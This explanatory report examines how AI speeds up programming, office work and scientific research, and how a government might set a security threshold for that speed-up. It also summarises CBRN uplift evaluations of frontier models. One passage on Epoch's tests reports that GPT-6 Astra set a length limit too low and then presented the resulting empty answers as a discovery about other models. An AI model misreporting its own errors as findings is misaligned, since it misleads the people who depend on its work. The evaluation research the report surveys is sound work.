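# How to define a national-security threshold for AI-accelerated research and other knowledge work

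## What would a national-security threshold for faster research be?

A national-security threshold for AI-accelerated research would specify how much AI may speed up a defined kind of work before a government treats the speed-up as a security matter, and what the government then does. No government has published such a threshold in working form. The US administration has a framework for advanced AI models, but had not released the text by October 2026. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, listed which models the framework covers among several questions that outsiders could not answer.

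A threshold is difficult to define because the same model can speed up both beneficial and dangerous work. Suppose a chemist uses it to search for a new drug, a programmer to find faults in a company's software, and a weapons designer to plan the production of a toxin. All three finish sooner, and much of the help they get is the same: summaries of papers, working code, and suggestions for what to try next. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives almost the same example, of a model that scientists could use to develop medicines and terrorists could use to develop toxins. The usual word for such a capability is "dual-use".

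The AI company Anthropic dealt with the problem in June 2026 by offering one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Unlike a company sorting its own customers, a regulator has to specify in advance, for every company, how much help is too much and for whom.

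### Work, speed and the point of comparison

Knowledge work is work that depends mainly on what a person knows, such as programming, scientific research, law, accounting and design. Most of it consists of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, calls cognitive tasks, which include analysing data, writing and programming. Research usually includes physical tasks too. A chemist, for example, has to make the compound as well as read and calculate.

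Acceleration is the factor by which AI shortens the time a defined piece of work takes, or raises its output. A task that takes ten hours without AI and four hours with it has an acceleration of 2.5. Many studies instead report the percentage change in time. If S is that change written as a fraction, the acceleration is 1/(1 + S). A 20% cut in time (S = −0.2) is therefore an acceleration of 1.25, and an acceleration of 3 requires a cut of two-thirds.

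Measuring time saved can give quite a different answer from measuring the value of output. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR had expected such a gap. When AI makes a task faster, people do more of it, including work they would previously have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that matter little to the project. The reported speed-up includes the time the dashboard would have taken without AI, even though hardly anyone would have spent that time on it.

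Uplift is how much better a given group of people does a task with AI than with the other tools it already has. Writers on AI do not use the word consistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute reserves it for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, without comparing human performance. A regulator who borrows an uplift figure without checking its definition could easily compare two unrelated things.

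Both acceleration and uplift are measured against a baseline, which specifies the people, tools and date used for comparison. Suppose last year's model made a programmer twice as fast as working without AI, and this year's makes them three times as fast. The new model's acceleration is 3 against working without AI but only 1.5 against working with its predecessor. Both figures are correct, but a rule with a cut-off of 2 would cover the model only on the first baseline. A baseline without AI is also getting harder to establish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines now have AI built in, so a comparison group with "only" internet access may be getting AI help too.

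General-purpose AI can perform a variety of tasks, and nobody can list its uses in advance, whereas a specialised system does one job. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that generality refers to the range of tasks a model can perform, while frontier status depends on how it compares with other models of its time. Koessler and colleagues noticed that the British government had changed its definition of frontier AI from a comparison with "today's most advanced models" to one with "the most advanced models", so the frontier now moves as models improve. A rule written for frontier models will therefore cover a different set of models each year, and a model can leave the category without becoming any less capable.

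### What a threshold consists of

A threshold has a measured quantity, a cut-off value, and a consequence when the quantity reaches that value. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A threshold can also have more than one cut-off, with conditions that apply between them. British nuclear regulation sets two for the yearly risk that a plant kills a member of the public. Above one in 10,000 the risk is unacceptable, and below one in a million it is broadly acceptable. Between such cut-offs, operators in safety-regulated industries must commonly keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

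Proposals about AI tend to be vaguer. One draft amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated June 18, defines a security risk to include AI's potential to "substantially facilitate" the development of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon. Under that definition, officials would assess how much easier AI makes weapons development, but the only cut-off is the word "substantially", which two reasonable officials could interpret very differently.

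Thresholds also differ in what they measure, and road traffic illustrates the main kinds. A law that keeps new riders off motorcycles above a certain engine size uses a proxy threshold, because engine size is easy to look up and stands in for danger. A driving test uses a capability threshold, because the examiner watches what the candidate can do. A city that lowers the speed limit on a road once injuries there pass a set number a year uses an impact threshold, because it measures effects that have already occurred.

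For AI, the proxy might be the amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold would refer to what the model can do in tests, and an impact threshold to something like how much sooner a weapon or an attack becomes feasible because people have the model. Koessler and colleagues describe the trade-off, but they write about "risk thresholds", which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. An impact threshold can also refer to a change that comes before any harm. Training computation is easy to measure early on but is a very imperfect guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide, though the danger also depends on how many malicious people there are, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Estimates of risk would be ideal but remain highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is tolerable, then working out which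 capabilities would exceed it, and mostly testing for those capabilities.

A speed-up can be a proxy, a measure of capability or a measure of impact, depending on what is being timed. A general speed-up in office work would be a rather distant proxy. A speed-up in finding software vulnerabilities in a controlled test measures the capability of the person and the model together. A speed-up measures impact only when it refers to a real project, such as the months a model takes off a particular weapons programme. Much of the confusion about a "speed threshold" probably comes from switching between these kinds of measurement, because they all use the same unit.

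### How faster work becomes a security problem

Faster work can affect national security by producing a single dangerous result, shortening a hostile group's or rival state's programme, or speeding up AI development itself.

A single result can cross the threshold if it is easy to copy and hard to undo. A flaw in software that every hospital runs would qualify, as would a new attack on a widely used cipher, and AI models did find weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. The person who finds the flaw or attack may be an academic with no bad intentions, so the important factor is lead time, meaning how long defenders have before the new attack becomes usable. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026), written for an advocacy group, argues that product releases "are now national security events" because models can uncover thousands of software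 vulnerabilities. But if every release counts as such an event, a threshold can't be used to distinguish between releases.

A hostile programme has many stages, including obtaining materials and training people, and AI may help with some and not others. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a tester must specify before measuring that help. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The study, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, specifies the type of attacker, the scale of attack and the stages a plan must cover. In biology, the attacker has taken at least one relevant college course but has not completed a degree in the field. The attack must be large enough to cause at least 100 casualties. The researchers compared AI help with public tools such as web search,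 and called the uplift "material" only if it was both statistically significant and meaningfully large. They also separated help with writing a plan from scratch from help with improving an existing one.

That test does not cover a rival state's weapons laboratory, which already has the experts that an amateur lacks and would mostly gain time from AI. A regulator can therefore infer little about states from a finding of no uplift for novices. A model could save a state laboratory a year and still be of no use to an amateur who cannot carry out the physical steps.

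AI development could threaten national security even if nobody involved is working on anything dangerous. Engineers at an AI company use its models to build better models, which then help to build the next ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could bring forward destructive capabilities, including those related to weapons of mass destruction. It warns that offensive capabilities might arrive before the defences against them, and that governments, which already take years to respond to a new technology, might not speed up to match. It also notes that the same automation could accelerate defensive tools, and that shortages of computing power could limit the whole effect. The paper proposes about 14 things to track, including how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, but it does not say what values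 should cause concern.

Some legislators already take this last concern as seriously as they take weapons. A draft amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated June 16, lists research capabilities "for producing increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" among those most significant for national security, along with chemical, biological and cyber capabilities and research in military domains.

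### Why average productivity is a poor guide

Productivity statistics weight each kind of work by how common it is. Security depends on how much harm the work could do, which has little to do with how common it is. If AI doubled the speed of every accountant in a country, average productivity would jump, but no weapon would be finished sooner. One researcher who found a practical attack on a cipher could threaten national security without changing that average.

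Even within weapons research, an average across domains can hide a large acceleration in one of them. Gupta and colleagues found that plans made with the model's help were sometimes rated equivalent to expert instruction, but they could confirm material uplift in only one of their four domains, the radiological. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model had an acceleration of 1 in three domains and 3 in the fourth. The average would be 1.5, so a cut-off of 2 applied to the average would miss the acceleration in the fourth domain.

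A national average barely reflects the development of AI, which is done by the staff of a few companies. Even a good figure for those companies would need careful interpretation. METR considers the change in the value of an employee's work closer than raw speed to what matters for AI progress, but still calls it a proxy. Average productivity is still modestly useful as a sign that the tools have improved enough to justify a closer look at particular kinds of work.

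### What a randomised trial adds

Asking people how much time AI saved them is the easiest way to measure acceleration, but they have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and they are not very good at that. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is no better, since keen adopters may already have been faster or had easier work.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing who uses AI, or which tasks they use it for. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are similar in everything except access to AI, including characteristics nobody recorded, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI.

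*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known example, a study run for METR. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. They defined the tasks before the flip, so splitting one job into several when using AI could not inflate the result. The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, an acceleration of about 0.84. The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, but the gap of roughly 40 percentage points between belief and measurement is still the reason to distrust self-reports.

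Trials have also become less reliable as AI tools have improved, because people are less willing to work without them. When METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. These were the tasks where people expected AI to help most, so the trial probably understated the speed-up. METR thinks newer tools make programmers faster, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

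*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a standard for claims based on trials that would help regulators as well as researchers. Each claim should specify the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the period, and the size of the effect with its uncertainty. It should also state that any broader conclusion needs more evidence. "AI doubles the speed of research" omits nearly all of these details. A claim about novices planning a radiological attack, with a named model compared against ordinary web search, could meet the standard. No such trial is possible for a rival state's weapons laboratory, so a regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence.

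## How much does AI speed up programming and office work?

Research on generative AI at work began with ordinary office tasks. Noy and Zhang published an experiment on professional writing in 2023, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gains in both settings went mainly to less experienced workers. Trials on programming came at about the same time. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers raced to write a small web server in a test of GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code and whole functions.

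According to He and colleagues, programmers in the early randomised trials finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster. "56% faster" could mean that a task takes 56% less time, which is an acceleration of 2.27, or that a programmer gets through 56% more work per hour, which is an acceleration of only 1.56. A cut-off of 2 would be met only under the first reading.

### Experienced programmers on their own projects

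In METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found that developers took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain. The developers averaged five years' experience on their projects but had only moderate experience with AI. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

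The second trial, which METR began in August 2025, had ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks in total. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

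The true speed-up is probably larger, because many people refused to take part or held tasks back. One participant admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Timing had become unreliable too, because some programmers worked on something else while they waited for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own.

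METR is considering several remedies. It could give everyone a fixed set of tasks, so that nobody could hold any back, but those tasks would be less like the programmers' real work. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. People would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more of them would probably refuse to take part.

Survey estimates are larger. The median respondent to METR's survey in early 2026 thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The March 2025 figure looks doubtful, because developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI at the time, though that trial studied different people and measured time rather than value. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or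 more questions. It could inspect public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have led them to correct their estimates, or to overcorrect. Bad guesses are unlikely to explain the whole difference between surveys and experiments, because most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that compared people's own estimates with measured results for the same people on the same measure.

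### A company that ordered a doubling

Company records don't depend on anyone's memory, and they can cover hundreds of people for years. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues usually review before merging.) He and colleagues obtained the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

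The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. It is harder to tell how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and early adopters were already more productive. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's output before and after that person first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

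On that comparison, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching 1.46 times the earlier level. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026. Better models, automated code review or something unrelated to AI could explain it. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two other statistical methods gave average gains from adopting AI of about 14% and 18%, neither of them significant at the 5% level.

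A public target also gives developers a reason to game it, for example by splitting one change into three to triple the count. This does not seem to have happened much, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests in general. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These figures do not show how valuable the additional code was.

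The additional code also gave reviewers more work. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company closed much of the gap with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though slower damage could have gone unnoticed. Elsewhere, 77.8% of 239 respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common.

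The gains also varied widely between people and between projects. The heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, although this may be because productive people use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The weak result on old code fits METR's finding of a slowdown on mature projects. The researchers who studied the company regard it as close to a best case, since it was keen on AI and put no limit on spending. Its monthly bill for one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

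### From written code to released software

A merged pull request may not lead to a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tried to trace AI's effect from writing code to products in use. They combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared AI users with matched developers over time. They measured coding activity by commits, which are saved sets of changes to code.

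Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. The gains were smaller at each later stage of software development. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the developers worked on 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases.

Lines of code exaggerate the gain from AI. Quartz (2026) reports that the middle generation of tools raised the number of lines by 741% but the number of commits by only 140%. A regulator would therefore estimate an acceleration of 8.4 times from lines and 2.4 times from commits.

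Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the stages where people still have to do the work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, more AI would add nothing unless human effort rose with it, so at 0.25 human effort is still a serious constraint. They also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

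### Models working without a person

That constraint would loosen if models could finish office work that nobody had to correct. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this on its own staff's work. In a first round in October, it tried six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

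Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders of that round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a discovery about those models. Anyone using that result would first have had to find the mistake, which would have reduced the time saved.

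Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in the November round met the standard. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of standard AI tests, so a high score on such an index does not guarantee acceptable work.

Epoch's test doesn't measure time, so it doesn't yield an acceleration figure. It does suggest that time savings may come in jumps. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A model that improves from meeting 60% of the requirements to meeting 90% may save its user some time, but someone still has to check everything. Once its work is reliably acceptable, most of the checking can stop too.

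### The economy as a whole

The gains are hard to find in national statistics. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI had so far had only a small effect on productivity growth. American productivity has picked up recently, but they think the causes probably predate generative AI. When the researchers did most of their analysis, which they completed by June 2026, most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

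Others think the same pickup is the start of larger gains. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that the economy was moving into the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which productivity disappoints at first, while firms spend money and time on reorganising, and then climbs. The computers that firms bought between the 1970s and 1990s are a precedent, since they raised productivity only when firms also changed how they worked. People mainly disagree about what caused the recent pickup, and a national total can't isolate AI's effect because it also includes everything else that changed in the same years.

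In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how much the boom in AI investment has added to demand. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imports made up about 1 percentage point of that. He concluded that the construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the rise in share prices. Furman left productivity gains out of the calculation and called the signs of them "debatable and not large". His estimate is not evidence of how much AI speeds up work, because the construction would have added the same 0.3% even if the data centres had then stood idle.

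### Why the measures disagree

Here are the main results for programming and technical work as accelerations.

| Study | What it compared | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Time per task | 0.84 |
| METR, second trial, returning programmers | Time per task | 1.22 |
| METR, second trial, newcomers | Time per task | 1.04 |
| METR, survey in early 2026 | Self-reported speed | 3 |
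| METR, survey in early 2026 | Self-reported value of work | 1.4 to 2 |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer | About 1.5 to 2.09 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits | 2.8 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Releases | 1.3 |

Some of the spread comes from differences in people, projects and dates. But the measures would give different results even for one person in one week. In an invented example, a programmer builds ten features in a 40-hour week, at four hours each, and her colleagues can review only ten. With AI, each feature takes her three hours, and an internal dashboard that would have taken ten hours without AI takes one. She now builds the ten features in 30 hours and spends the other ten hours on ten dashboards, each worth a tenth of a feature to her employer.

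A trial that timed her on features would measure an acceleration of 4/3, or 1.33. A count of finished items would rise from 10 to 20, an acceleration of 2. If she were asked in a survey how long this week's work would have taken without AI, she would correctly answer 140 hours instead of 40, an acceleration of 3.5. Her employer got the equivalent of 11 features instead of 10, so the value of her output rose by a factor of 1.1. These four figures differ even though all are correct, and a real survey would also include errors of memory.

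### Which measure a security regulator could use

Employers naturally measure economic value, but that measure would mislead a security regulator. Much of the shrinkage Demirer and colleagues found happens because companies review code, coordinate with colleagues and look for customers. Someone trying to break into a hospital's computers needs only one working attack and no customers, so the 30% rise in releases could understate how much AI helps an attacker. The 180% rise in commits is no better an estimate, because an attacker also has to test the code, get it into the target system and avoid detection.

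Self-reports are easy to collect, and METR thinks they are worth collecting inside AI companies, preferably from managers or productivity researchers and with questions about value. A regulator could use them to decide what to investigate. Attaching a legal consequence to them would be a mistake, because the errors are large and a company that knew the cut-off would have a reason to report a number below it.

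Companies already keep the records needed to count output, and these counts capture changes over time that a short trial would miss. But developers can change what they count as one item. The checks that He and colleagues ran on the size and type of pull requests would help, but those checks required full access to the company's records. A regulator would need the same access, and would do better to count completed results, such as confirmed software vulnerabilities, than lines of code or commits.

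Of the four measures, task time probably comes closest to what a security threshold needs, provided the task is relevant to security and the time is measured until the result works. A regulator can apply it to one kind of work at a time and measure it in a randomised trial. METR's second trial suggests that the regulator should fix the tasks in advance and pay people enough to do some of them without AI. The regulator would still need to report the result with its confidence interval. The returning programmers' 18% time saving is compatible with accelerations from 0.92 to 1.61, so the trial could not have shown whether they were above or below a cut-off of 1.5.

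## How much does AI speed up scientific research?

A trial like METR's, which timed individual programming tasks, would be difficult to run on whole research projects, because a research question can take years or turn out to have no answer. The evidence on science comes instead from surveys, publication records, tests on research problems, and results that AI has already produced. The gains range from a few hours saved each week to proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

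### What scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

Saving seven hours a week is a modest acceleration. A scientist who works 45 hours a week with AI would have needed about 52 hours to do the same work without it, an acceleration of about 1.16. Checking AI's output may reduce this. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. If the seven hours don't already allow for that, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking has an acceleration of about 1.12.

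These estimates depend on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, and the programmers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The scientists also came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent AI users.

Some of the survey's other questions are easier to answer. Of the scientists, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. People can probably notice a growing backlog more reliably than they can imagine a week without AI, although a backlog can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a grant running out.

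AI companies can also see what scientists use their models for. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in the ordinary Claude apps and 48.1% in Claude Code, although researchers spend only an estimated 27.6% of their time on it. They spend a similar share, 28.6%, gathering data, but this accounted for only about 12% of sessions, partly because much of it is physical work. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

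These logs measure use, but they don't reliably show whether a session saved time or wasted it. Anthropic's researchers tried to estimate speed from use with an economic model. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, gives their results for statistics and computer science. Research output would be about twice as high with current AI capabilities, and up to 15 or 16 times as high if AI did every step that isn't physical. The researchers present both figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions.

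Scientists' expectations are even weaker evidence. In OpenAI's survey, 97.6% of 250 respondents expected AI to bring forward an important discovery in their field. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that they were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI.

### Publication records and the problem of cause

Publication records show how many papers millions of scientists have finished. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers built a program that recognises the style of abstracts rewritten by a language model. They counted a scientist as an AI user from the first paper the program flagged, then compared the output of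 users and similar non-users before and after that date.

Starting to use AI was associated with a 36.2% rise in papers in the archive that covers physics, mathematics and computer science, a 52.9% rise in the biology archive and a 59.8% rise in the social science archive. If AI caused these rises, it accelerated paper output by a factor of 1.36 to 1.60, but Kusumegi and colleagues state that they did not establish the cause. The apparent start of AI use will tend to fall in a productive period even if AI has no effect, because a scientist who posts five papers in a good year gives the detection program five chances to flag one.

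Scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions also gained more (between 43.0% and 89.3%, depending on the archive) than those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (between 23.7% and 46.2%). Much of the effect therefore probably came from help with writing in English, which gets a paper out sooner but doesn't speed up the research behind it.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024 preprint; published in *Nature* in 2026) reported a much larger gap. It examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not. Most of that period came before chatbots, and the AI was typically machine learning that finds patterns in data, so the figure is poor evidence about today's general-purpose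 models.

It also compares scientists who used AI with scientists who didn't. Hao and colleagues counted scientists as AI users if they had published a paper that used AI, and only 0.75% of the papers did. If those papers were scattered among scientists at random, someone with one paper would have a 0.75% chance of counting as an AI user, while someone with 30 papers would have a chance of about 20%. AI users would then be more prolific on average even if AI had no effect on their output. The gap remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully identify the cause.

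More papers may not mean proportionately more knowledge. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, mostly because they clustered in areas with plentiful data. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) bases its title claim on a search for changes in language, topics and structure across about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025.

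### The study that MIT disowned

For a few months, one study seemed to show that AI caused research to speed up. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described a company laboratory with 1,018 scientists, which had supposedly introduced an AI tool for designing materials to its teams in random order, much as in a randomised trial. It reported that the tool led to 44% more new materials and 39% more patent applications. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper publicly.

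In May 2025 MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and from the journal that was considering it. Toner-Rodgers had already left the university. MIT cited student privacy law and did not publish its internal review, so outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong.

The paper had looked careful. It reported 447 replies to a survey of the laboratory's scientists, for example, and compared the survey's response rate with the usual rate in leading economics journals. But readers had no way to check the data, and a regulator who had based a cut-off on the results would have had to start again six months later. The same could happen with other evidence on AI and productivity, since much of it comes from private company records. A regulator should want several independent studies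 before choosing a cut-off, and the right to inspect the data behind at least some of them.

### Tests on research problems

A test with known answers isn't affected by which scientists choose to use AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. One problem is to adapt a published calculation about a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions and solve the resulting equations numerically. This took an author of the published calculation about a day.

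The researchers gave the problems to AI agents that could search the web and run their own programs but got no human hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of about $2.33. At first it appeared to get several more wrong, but the specialists then found mistakes in their own solutions. Without web access, it still solved 46.

Each agent attempted the full set only once. If the 50 problems are treated as a random sample, Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 89%. Some specialists had used AI while preparing their solutions, so the researchers could not rule out that answers had leaked.

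How much an agent accelerates research depends partly on the time people spend specifying the calculation and checking the answer, which a success rate leaves out. In a hypothetical example, a physicist who would need eight hours for a calculation spends one hour describing it to the agent and another checking the result. If she does other work in between, her acceleration on that calculation is 4. A colleague from a neighbouring field might need 40 hours for the same calculation without the agent, but only five with it: two to describe the problem and three to check the answer. His acceleration is 8 with the same model.

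Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. Much of a physicist's skill goes into choosing a question and turning it into a calculation. In the researchers' experience, current agents have poor taste in problems and are not good at switching to a simpler related problem when the original proves too hard. This may be why agents had not yet produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The researchers say they cannot quantify these impressions.

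That limitation reduces the security risk less than it might seem to. A group trying to reproduce an existing weapon knows what it wants to build, and many of its calculations will be adaptations of published ones. An agent that excels at routine calculations with known methods could therefore help such a group a lot while contributing little to the progress of physics.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the weaker models in the test, still solved 27 of the 50 problems at about 75 cents each. Anyone can download its weights, and its developer cannot take back downloaded copies or see what people do with them.

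### Finished results in mathematics and software

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives *n* raised to a power slightly above 1, and the power falls towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

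*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics in one shot. In it, mathematicians also present a shorter version of the proof that they verified themselves. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a version in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This version assumes only two earlier theorems without checking them.

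Another result concerned matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps, and decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) set out the method for other computer scientists that same month. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this contradicts an old conjecture that the exponent is 2. If the conjecture had been true, multiplying two large tables would take hardly more steps than writing out the numbers in them.

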